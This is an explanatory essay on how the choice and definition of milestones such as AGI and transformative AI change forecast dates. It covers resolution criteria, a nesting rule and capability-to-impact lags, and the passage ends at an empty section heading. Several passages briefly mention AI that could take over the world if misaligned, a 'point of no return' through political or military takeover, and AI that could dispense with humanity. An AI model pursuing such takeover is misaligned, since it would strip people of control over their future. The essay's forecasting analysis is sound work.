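# How the definition of the milestone affects forecasts of near-term transformative AI

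## What a forecast of advanced AI is a forecast of

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some new level of ability or have some new effect on the world. They come from surveys of AI researchers, websites where thousands of people post probabilities, models that extrapolate computing power, and individuals who publish their own judgment. Forecasters use many names for what they are predicting. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and *transformative AI* means AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, but writers disagree about exactly what would qualify as either. *Milestone* is a neutral word for whatever event or level of ability is being forecast.

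Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much closer in recent years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI around 2070 when asked in 2020, and around 2033 by early 2026. Governments and companies now plan around such dates, but critics suspect that the milestones are easier to reach than the consequences people attach to them. Whether the critics are right depends first on what the forecasts mean.

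### Timelines and median dates

In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date a milestone arrives, with some years more likely than others. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, so someone with a median of 2035 thinks it is as likely to arrive after 2035 as before. Few people outside the field understand a forecast date this way. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), remarks that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

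Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's probability curve for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then because the curve has a long right tail. His median date was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. The curve puts 28% of the probability in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A newspaper could accurately report this forecast as "2028", "2030" or "perhaps not for 25 years".

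### Naming the milestone

"AI by 2030" is an uninformative forecast unless the forecaster names the milestone. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, collected reactions from people who have thought about the term for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig had already declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Ben Goertzel, who championed the term when it was unfashionable, finds that Astra does only things he could do himself, though faster, and thinks that it lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree on every fact about Astra and still date AGI years apart. The State of AI Report (2026),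 an investor's review of the field, lists "AGI 2027" among its predictions for the coming year without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to settle at the end of 2027 whether the prediction came true.

Ord thinks the term "AGI" is useful, though some commentators conclude otherwise. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers climbing toward it can't identify the step at which they enter it, but they are still right to prepare for poor visibility. The concept is most useful when AGI is far off and least useful near its boundary, which he thinks AI is already starting to reach.

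Forecasters who want a checkable answer write *resolution criteria*, the conditions that decide whether a milestone has arrived. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a question about AGI to its standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The event to forecast was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Under these criteria, a system that only its developer could use would not count, nor would one that cost ten times as much as human labor, but a system could qualify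 without being able to do physical work.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening at all. If it happens before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A headline of "experts say 2050" omits that condition. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median date falls somewhere between those years. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The same post also defines the milestone inconsistently. A footnote describes it as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a different threshold from the 90th percentile.

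Writers often misstate the milestone that a forecast refers to, and the error can be large. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe high-level machine intelligence, the milestone in the best-known surveys of AI researchers, as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Sarma and colleagues take their dates from surveys that asked about unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a far more demanding condition.

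Written criteria have a drawback, because a condition that outsiders can check is seldom the thing people care about. Metaculus has one question on a weak form of AGI and another on a stronger form. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weak form required one system to do things such as solve the mathematics section of a US college entrance test from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms must narrow the target in this way to make it resolvable, that narrower targets are easier to hit, and that prediction markets therefore probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. That is plausible for the weak question but less clear for the stronger one, which includes a test of robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a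 careers charity, calls the criteria too strict because they include robotics, which lags behind software, and too loose because they don't require long projects or new scientific insight.

### The nesting rule

For many pairs of milestones, the effect of moving the bar follows from logic alone. Suppose that meeting milestone B always means having met milestone A. Then in every possible future A arrives no later than B, and every future in which B has arrived by a given date is also one in which A has. So, for any date *t*,

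P(A by *t*) ≥ P(B by *t*).

The same view of the future can give different median dates for different milestones. Suppose A is "AI can do everything that a remote software engineer does" and B is "AI can do everything that any remote worker does". A forecaster considers ten futures equally likely, and A arrives by the end of 2030 in five of them. B requires A, so it can arrive by then only in those five, and the forecaster thinks it does in three. The probabilities for 2030 are therefore 50% for A and 30% for B. By the end of 2036, A has arrived in eight futures and B in five. The median date is 2030 for A and 2036 for B.

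A less demanding definition therefore makes the forecast arrival date earlier, or leaves it unchanged if the two milestones arrive together. The same holds for removing a single clause. If the Forecasting Research Institute's definition had no limit on cost, a consistent forecaster's probability of arrival by any given year would be the same or higher.

The rule gives the direction of the change but not its size, which is an empirical question. The gap may be a few months, or it may be the 69 years that separated the median dates for two similar-sounding milestones in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The rule also applies only to a single forecaster's dates, so an optimist's date for a hard milestone can easily fall before a pessimist's date for an easy one. For many pairs of milestones, neither includes the other, and the definitions don't show which should come first. For example, a system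 could do most remote jobs but fail the robotics test in the stronger Metaculus question, or pass every test in that question but be unable to hold down a remote job.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

One large source of confusion is the difference between when an AI first exists and when it changes the world. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability* begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* begins when people build that ability into widely used products and ways of working. *Transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major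 labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

The researcher's date and the economist's are compatible only if about fifteen years can pass between the first such system and its large effects on work. The length of that lag is itself a forecast, and someone who expects two years cannot accept both dates. History offers some support for a long lag, since productivity gains across US manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. But Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will follow the same schedule, because software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and because a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment.

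For a single capability, the three stages happen in order, because a system must exist before anyone can deploy it and must be used before it can change the labor market. The capability date is therefore always the earliest of the three. This order may not hold across different capabilities. AI well short of AGI might disrupt the labor market first, in which case the economist's event would come before the computer scientist's.

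Which stage matters depends on the decision. Safety and security measures have to be timed to capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used. Policy on schools and jobs can wait for more of the economic evidence. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants role-played a response to AGI, and their recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

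### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions and targets explain much of the apparent disagreement over dates, but that substantial disagreement remains among forecasters who share definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organization and have the same data still reach very different views. Sarma and colleagues reached this judgment by reviewing the literature and did not measure how much of the disagreement each cause explains, but some forecasts in Ord's essay support it.

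| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as well and as quickly as a human, for any white-collar work | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
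| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Erdil's date is the latest in the table, but his milestone looks easier than Kokotajlo's, since an AI that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could presumably do remote jobs too. By the nesting rule, Erdil's date for Kokotajlo's milestone should then be 2045 or later, at least fifteen years after Kokotajlo's own. Part of that gap could still come from comparing different stages, if by "full automation" Erdil means that employers have actually replaced the workers. A cleaner comparison comes from 2023, when Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were still very different, although their probability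 distributions overlapped a good deal.

When the forecasting company FutureSearch tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change over time, it compares only people whose definitions of AGI overlap. Its shared definition of AGI is AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

### The argument from broad uncertainty

Many people who take early arrival seriously argue from how little anyone knows, without claiming that early arrival is the most likely outcome. Someone who cannot say whether a milestone will arrive in the 2030s or the 2080s has to spread probability over all those decades, including the next one. An 80% chance spread evenly over the years from 2027 to 2100 gives each decade about 11%, and the next decade gets more if fast recent progress is a reason to lean toward the near term. On this view, planning as if nothing will happen in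 the next decade assumes more knowledge of the future than anyone has. Tom Davidson formalized this argument in 2021. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, he set aside the inner workings of AI, treated the effort to build AGI as a series of trials that had so far failed, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Ord, writing after five more years of progress, gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years, although his median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

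A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that applies this reasoning to superintelligence, objects that any single decade deserves a very small probability because there are so many possible decades. Spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years would indeed give each decade about 1%. But an even spread treats the present as a typical decade, which is hard to defend when AI is improving as fast as it is now.

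The same argument can be applied to any milestone, so each result holds only for the milestone used. Someone might spread their uncertainty over five decades for AI that can do most remote jobs and over fifteen for AI that remakes the economy, and would therefore assign the two milestones different probabilities for the next decade. By the nesting rule, a 20% chance of a hard milestone by 2035 implies at least a 20% chance of any easier milestone it includes, but a 20% chance of the easier one sets no minimum for the harder one.

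Ord's own account is open to this complaint. He sets the threshold at dramatic, civilization-wide change and gives three examples: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the LessWrong forum replied that these could happen years apart and in different orders, and would need three separate distributions. Ord's later definition, quoted in the table, combines two of the three. It is more precise, but a single curve still cannot show how long one of the two conditions might hold without the other.

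In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define their milestone before giving any date. They use "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. By "short timelines" they mean its development before the end of this decade. They call this plausible without giving a probability, and conclude that their safety methods must be ones that developers can put in place at any time.

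The forecasts they cite as evidence concern milestones other than Exceptional AGI, as they acknowledge. Davidson's 8% was for programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as *any* human at no greater cost. That bar is higher than theirs, so anyone who accepts his figure should give Exceptional AGI at least that probability. The forecast they single out as the best support for short timelines is an 80% probability on Metaculus, as of October 2024, that an AI would pass a strict Turing test by 2029. To pass, it must convince at least two of three judges that it is human, after a two-hour interview with each. An AI could do that with the knowledge of an ordinary adult. If Exceptional AGI is harder, its probability by 2029 is at most 80% and could be anywhere below that.

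## The charge, and three ways a milestone can make arrival look nearer

Critics of near-term forecasts suspect that mismatches like the one in Shah and colleagues' evidence are common, and that advanced AI looks close partly because forecasters are predicting when something easier than what people hope for or fear will arrive.

The complaint mixes three accusations, and each needs its own evidence. A forecaster may choose an easy milestone when harder ones were available. A writer may keep an established name, such as "AGI", but use it for an easier milestone. Or someone may forecast an easy milestone and then describe the consequences of a hard one. People can do any of these honestly, and doing one doesn't imply doing the others.

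### Choosing an easier target

Every forecaster has to choose a milestone, and by the nesting rule an easier milestone gives a date at least as early as a harder one. Pointing out that a harder milestone exists therefore shows very little, because one always does. To support the accusation, a critic must also show that a harder milestone would have suited the discussion better and that the forecaster passed it over because its date was later.

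A forecaster's dates for both milestones, and any reasons given at the time, would be useful evidence. Repeated changes of milestone would be stronger. For example, a forecaster might predict the automation of all work, switch to office work when robots lag behind, and then switch to programming when office work lags too, keeping the early date each time.

Some forecasters openly choose a nearer milestone. In a podcast excerpt reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, Patel's "ultimate definition" of AGI is an AI that can do about 98% of jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human. For near-term debates he prefers the automation of 95% of white-collar work, because he sees a clear path to it, whereas robotics is slower. He picks the easier milestone partly because it is nearer, which is what critics object to, but he also names the harder one. Readers could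 still be confused if someone repeats his date without his definition.

A forecaster can also make arrival look nearer by choosing an easy bar from the start. In August 2025, the consulting firm Forrester published criteria that divided AGI into stages. To reach the first stage, "competent AGI", a system has to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that OpenAI's Astra had met that bar. Critics can't fairly accuse Forrester of loosening its criteria after the fact, but they can still object that a system confined to one domain isn't general.

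Skeptics also choose which milestones to measure AI against. In April 2025, one skeptic forecast that on January 1, 2030, AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The skeptic cited, among other evidence, ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people solve easily but on which the best AI models then scored below 5%. The skeptic argued that the choice of tasks matters enormously and that a bad measure of intelligence can be worse than none, comparing such measures to counting smiles to measure happiness. Others replied that the designers had selected puzzles that were hard for AI, so low scores were weak evidence about AI in general.

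AI has since improved a lot on this kind of test. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Low scores in 2025 also did not prove that AGI was far away.

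### Loosening the definition

The accusation of loosening holds only if a term once had a reasonably settled meaning, people now use it for something easier, and the early date depends on the easier meaning. Dated texts can establish the first two points. Establishing the third requires comparing what would qualify as AGI under each definition.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this accusation in 2023 against Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term AGI. Legg had written that AGI, by which he meant AI "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", was not too far off. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that "drops the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7". He argued that nobody would buy a calculator because it was better than the average person at arithmetic, and that people should expect AGI to do what they ask or decline.

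In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He reports that Legg and Goertzel both accepted his wording. Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet, for which he and Ernest Davis proposed concrete tests, including explaining a film's plot and its characters' motives after watching it, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and converting mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Untrained people could do three of the tests but not the other two. Marcus takes this as evidence that the field used to expect more of AGI than matching an ordinary person.

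A definition can only loosen one that came before it, so the order of events matters. Marcus gives two different dates for the definition. His reply to Legg places it about 18 months earlier, which would be 2022 at the latest and before the release of ChatGPT, while *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* dates it to May 2023. Both dates precede Legg's statement, but only the earlier one supports the claim that standards fell once language models became popular.

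It is less clear that Legg's lower bar made AGI look near. Marcus listed things that machines could not do in 2023, such as handling unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a new film, and learning the rules of chess from instructions. Typical people can do all of these, so a machine that failed at them would also fall short of Legg's definition, unless they were among the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows. The two bars differ mostly on tasks that people do badly, such as multiplying long numbers, where Marcus asks for a calculator's reliability, more than the human reliability in his own definition. His examples were good evidence that AGI had not arrived by either standard, but weaker evidence that Legg had made it look closer by changing the standard.

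Marcus also objects to economic definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus considers this a retreat from generality, because separate narrow systems could in principle take over every job one at a time. But OpenAI published the charter in 2018, years before Marcus wrote his definition, so the charter's definition cannot be a later loosening of his. It is also not clearly easier to satisfy. A system could be as flexible and reliable as a person and still not outperform people at most work, so either definition could be met without the other.

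A stronger example is the report that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits. A company can earn profits without having a general system, and Marcus remarks that by that measure the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. He also criticizes people who discuss AGI without defining it, and this criticism applies to the AGI announcements that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made in September 2026.

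People on the other side accuse skeptics of raising the bar. Legg wrote in 2023 that some now set it so high that most humans would not pass. Musser describes a longer history in which the field redrew the line between machines and people after each advance, such as victories at chess and Go, to keep the two apart. AI companies are now trying to erase that line. Agüera y Arcas thinks many people who say "AGI" today mean what he would call superintelligence. Someone who believes this can declare that AGI has arrived without thinking they have lowered the bar.

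Forrester accuses Marcus himself of moving the bar, because he helped develop one definition of AGI but now argues from the ten tasks in a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes the bet, in which Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disagree over whether AI will be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. The bet is older than the definition, so Marcus did not devise the tasks to raise the bar afterward. But Forrester also says that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. The bet's terms partly support this, because the tasks come from two of Marcus's essays, one proposing criteria for AGI and the other for intelligence on par with leading humans. A system might therefore meet the first essay's criteria for AGI and still do fewer than eight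 of the tasks.

None of these disputes settles whether anyone acted in bad faith. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, write that weaker definitions often appeared alongside "growing commercial and strategic incentives". That shows a possible motive, but proving that it caused the change in definitions would take more direct evidence, such as internal documents or a company using a strict definition in private and a loose one in public.

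Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has voiced the same suspicion about his industry. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him about OpenAI chief Sam Altman's wish that everyone would agree AGI had already gone by. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". His own definition requires physical skill and all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Even so, he expected AGI in five to ten years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports another interview in which he saw a "very good chance" of it within five. Hassabis has commercial interests too, and his dates may be wrong, but a loose definition cannot explain why they are early.

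Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dispute what a definition should measure, arguing that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among pictures they have never seen, but this does not show that they reason abstractly. Likewise, a model's good test results do not show that it has human-like judgment. The difference in process matters for a forecast of AI's effects when it leads to different behavior, as when a medical model that tests well becomes unstable after a small change in conditions. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker has reason to care about such failures. If the system's work holds up in every condition the job involves, the process behind it makes little difference to the job.

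### Claiming the consequences of a harder milestone

A forecaster can define a milestone exactly, never change the definition, and still mislead by attaching the wrong consequences to it. This charge holds only if the forecast is for an easy milestone, the claimed consequences require a harder one, and the forecaster has given no good reason to expect the harder one soon afterward. A critic can check this by comparing the resolution criteria with the claimed consequences and looking for an argument that connects them. The mistake is the same whether it is deliberate or careless.

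The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, makes a charge of this kind when it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that the milestone is so abstract and absolute that people use it to justify almost any harm or expense. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate because, he said, humans aren't organized to solve climate change anyway. The institute takes him to imply that the world should build more data centers because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. But a forecast of when AI will match people at office work is not a forecast of when climate change will be solved, which would also take political agreement and a great deal of construction. The institute complains that people who offered earlier technologies as quick fixes at least had to explain how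 they would work, while people who invoke AGI often skip the explanation.

It makes a similar point about tests. Companies present high scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath as signs that AGI is near, but both tests consist of closed-ended questions, which the institute considers poor stand-ins for promised achievements such as curing cancer. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and AI has now gone beyond exam questions in mathematics. The society also relays OpenAI's announcement that a more capable internal model had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that OpenAI had used Astra to formalize and verify it. This work doesn't show when AI might cure cancer, which depends on laboratory work and clinical trials as well as reasoning.

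The institute also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is a separate objection, because it is a reason to expect AGI later regardless of what consequences people think it would have.

Sometimes the label alone causes the mismatch. In an online discussion of a report that cited a Metaculus forecast, one reader objected that the term "AGI" has associations that the question's resolution criteria don't support. The report's author had thought the criteria implied the ordinary meaning of the term, and asked whether to change the text. Nobody was trying to mislead. The reader added that forecasters might answer the question the label suggests to them instead of the one in the written criteria. If they all did, their date would be for the harder milestone. The reader expected the exact criteria to influence forecasters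 a good deal, which seems right, since Metaculus uses those criteria to score each forecast.

The problem is subtler when a milestone covers a wide range of ability. Anthropic has forecast what it calls "powerful AI", which would exceed the most capable humans at a list of tasks, work on its own for weeks at a time, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research notes that it isn't entirely clear whether the term refers to a fairly broad range of capability. If it does, a system at the bottom of the range could fulfill the forecast while the consequences people expect from the full description were still some way off.

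### The reply that early milestones matter more

Forecasters accused of picking easy targets have a good general reply. People use forecasts to decide when to act, and sometimes the chance to act ends before the hardest milestone arrives. Safeguards that have to be ready when a dangerous ability first appears would come too late if they were timed to AI's transformation of the economy, even though that transformation would be the larger event.

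Kokotajlo worked out this reply in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster economic growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's advances, but they might depend on different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them, so nobody should assume that they will happen at the same time. On this view, a forecast of when AI speeds up growth could miss the event that matters.

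Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before economic growth accelerates. AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace them across the whole economy, but a single AI that cost a million dollars a day might be affordable as the power behind a political faction. New factories and products take years to build, while political or military takeovers can be quicker. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, which would have been very hard for others to reverse, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such historical comparisons, and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

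This reply justifies choosing an early milestone but not giving it the name of a later one, so it doesn't answer Marcus's complaint about definitions. It also needs a limit. Every milestone has some earlier step leading up to it, and a forecaster who may always pick an earlier one "because it matters for decisions" could justify any date. The forecaster has to say which decision depends on the milestone and what people would lose by waiting. People also might not recognize Kokotajlo's own milestone, the point of no return, when they passed it. He prefers a definition that captures what matters but is hard to make precise over a precise one that misses it, while Metaculus makes the opposite compromise.

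The reply also exposes forecasters to a fair test, which is whether the consequences they claim follow from the milestone they actually forecast. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) gives similar advice. Toner points out that AI is much better at some things than others, so systems may meet different definitions of AGI at very different times. Anyone who predicts a dramatic change should therefore name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. Toner pairs several milestones with the change that each could bring:

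| Milestone | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| AI research that runs without people | A rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive and permanent job losses |
| AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with humanity |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | A radical change in how people should treat AI |

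A forecast for one of these milestones does not give a date for the consequences in the other rows without a further argument. For example, AI could match people's adaptability while still depending on them to run power stations and chip factories.

A forecaster can pass the test in two ways. The consequence may follow directly from the forecast milestone, as job losses among programmers could follow from AI that does all of a programmer's work more cheaply. Or the forecaster may argue that the first milestone will soon lead to a harder one, as people do when they say AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement. That argument depends on how long the lag between the two milestones is.

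### How much a lag changes the probability

A simple model shows how much the lag matters. Suppose that an easier milestone, A, has a constant *hazard* of 2.5% a year. The hazard is the chance that A arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that A has not arrived after ten years is about 78%, so the chance that it has is 22%. Writing *h* for the hazard and *t* for the number of years,

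P(A by *t*) = 1 − e^(−*ht*).

A harder milestone, B, can arrive only after A. The lag between them is random, with a mean of *L* years, and it doesn't depend on when A arrives. It follows an exponential distribution, which means that once A has arrived, B is equally likely to arrive in any year in which it is still outstanding. For B to arrive by year *t*, A has to arrive in some earlier year *s*, and the lag then has to fit into the remaining *t* − *s* years. Adding up the probability over every possible *s* gives

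P(B by *t*) = 1 − [e^(−*ht*) − *hL* e^(−*t*/*L*)] / (1 − *hL*),

provided that *hL* is not exactly 1. With *h* = 0.025 and *t* = 10, the results are:

| Mean lag between A and B | Chance of B within ten years | Chance of B in time, if A arrives within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 22% | 100% |
| 1 year | 20% | 91% |
| 2 years | 18% | 82% |
| 5 years | 13% | 58% |
| 10 years | 8% | 38% |
| 20 years | 5% | 22% |

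A forecaster who quotes A's probability while describing B's consequences gives a figure of 22%. If the mean lag between A and B is one year, the right figure is 20%, and the difference would affect few decisions. If the mean lag is ten years, the right figure is 8%, and the forecaster has made B look more than two and a half times as likely as it is. The accusation therefore matters more the longer the lag, and a critic who shows only that A is easier than B has not shown that the forecast is very misleading.

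The effect of the lag also depends on the period the forecast covers. Over fifty years, the same ten-year lag lowers the probability only from 71% to 62%. A's median date is about 28 years away and B's about 39, so the median moves by roughly the length of the lag. The choice of milestone most distorts forecasts for the next few years, where a ten-year lag removes most of the probability.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real milestone. The gaps between the dates people give for real milestones vary widely, up to the 69 years in the 2023 survey. The assumption that the lag doesn't depend on when A arrives is also doubtful. If A arrives early because AI in general is improving fast, B will probably follow sooner than usual, and the model's near-term probability for B is too low. If A arrives early because it needed much less ability than people expected, the lag could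 be longer than usual, and the model's probability is too high.

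## "Transformative AI", a bar set by effects

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world rather than by an AI's abilities, as AGI and superintelligence are, according to the LessWrong forum's entry on the term. A forecast of transformative AI should therefore account for any lag between an ability and its effects. But many writers forecast when an ability will exist and call that the arrival of transformative AI, which leaves out the lag.

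### Karnofsky's definition

Most later definitions go back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky was explaining why Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, under which an AI has to pass only one of three tests:

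- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.

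The second test is the only one of the three that an AI could pass without any change in the world. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thinks that anything meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the short one. This judgment is itself a forecast, since it assumes that AI able to do most jobs would go on to transform the economy.

The second test uses 2016 as its base year because the meaning of "most human tasks" would otherwise change as machines take over old work and people move to new work. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) estimate that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800.

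Karnofsky deliberately defined transformative AI more broadly than AGI. His definition would include an AI that lacks many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. He included such systems because their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention, and because his view of the timing depended on there being many possible routes to transformative AI, some of which don't require copying most of what the brain does. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

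"Transformative AI" is a broad enough term that Karnofsky could also use forecasts of harder milestones as evidence. In a survey of leading AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Karnofsky thought that milestone was mostly harder than his own, so by the nesting rule the survey supported at least a similar chance of transformative AI. He gave the survey little weight because he suspected that the researchers had answered without much thought.

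### How large the change has to be

An AI can meet this bar without human-like generality, but its effects must be extremely large. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

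Muehlhauser's footnote on timing also affects what a date for transformative AI means. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within its forecast period, only a decent chance that developments in AI would by then have more or less "locked in" such an impact. He compares this to Britain's industrial revolution, whose effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810 even though most of them came later. On this reading, transformative AI could arrive decades before anyone sees the transformation, so people living through its arrival might not be able to tell, and nobody could score the forecast at the time.

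### Three hard cases

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought existing definitions were still too vague and proposed three grades of transformative AI, each tied to historical examples. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. The grades differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. The historical examples help to test Karnofsky's definition.

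The first case is a narrow system that reshapes warfare. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers fight and threaten each other but left most of the economy and daily life as they were. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI with this kind of effect "narrowly transformative", and suggest that drone swarms built with existing technology could be an example. Under Karnofsky's definition, such a system would not qualify unless its effects spread much further. An autonomous army that let one government rule the world permanently would have a strong claim to qualify, even though it could only fight.

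Electricity is a harder case because it changed almost everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI on this scale "transformative AI", but they observe that electricity did not change the nature of civilization as farming did, or raise measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. An AI as important as electricity would therefore fall short of Karnofsky's bar. Only their highest category, "radically transformative AI", matches it.

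Suppose a company builds an AI that can do most of the jobs that existed in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people, and a government forbids anyone to use it. The AI passes Karnofsky's second test as soon as it exists, but it never meets his short definition because it causes no transition. A forecaster using the detailed definition could be right about the date even if the economy never changed.

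### Versions that lowered the bar

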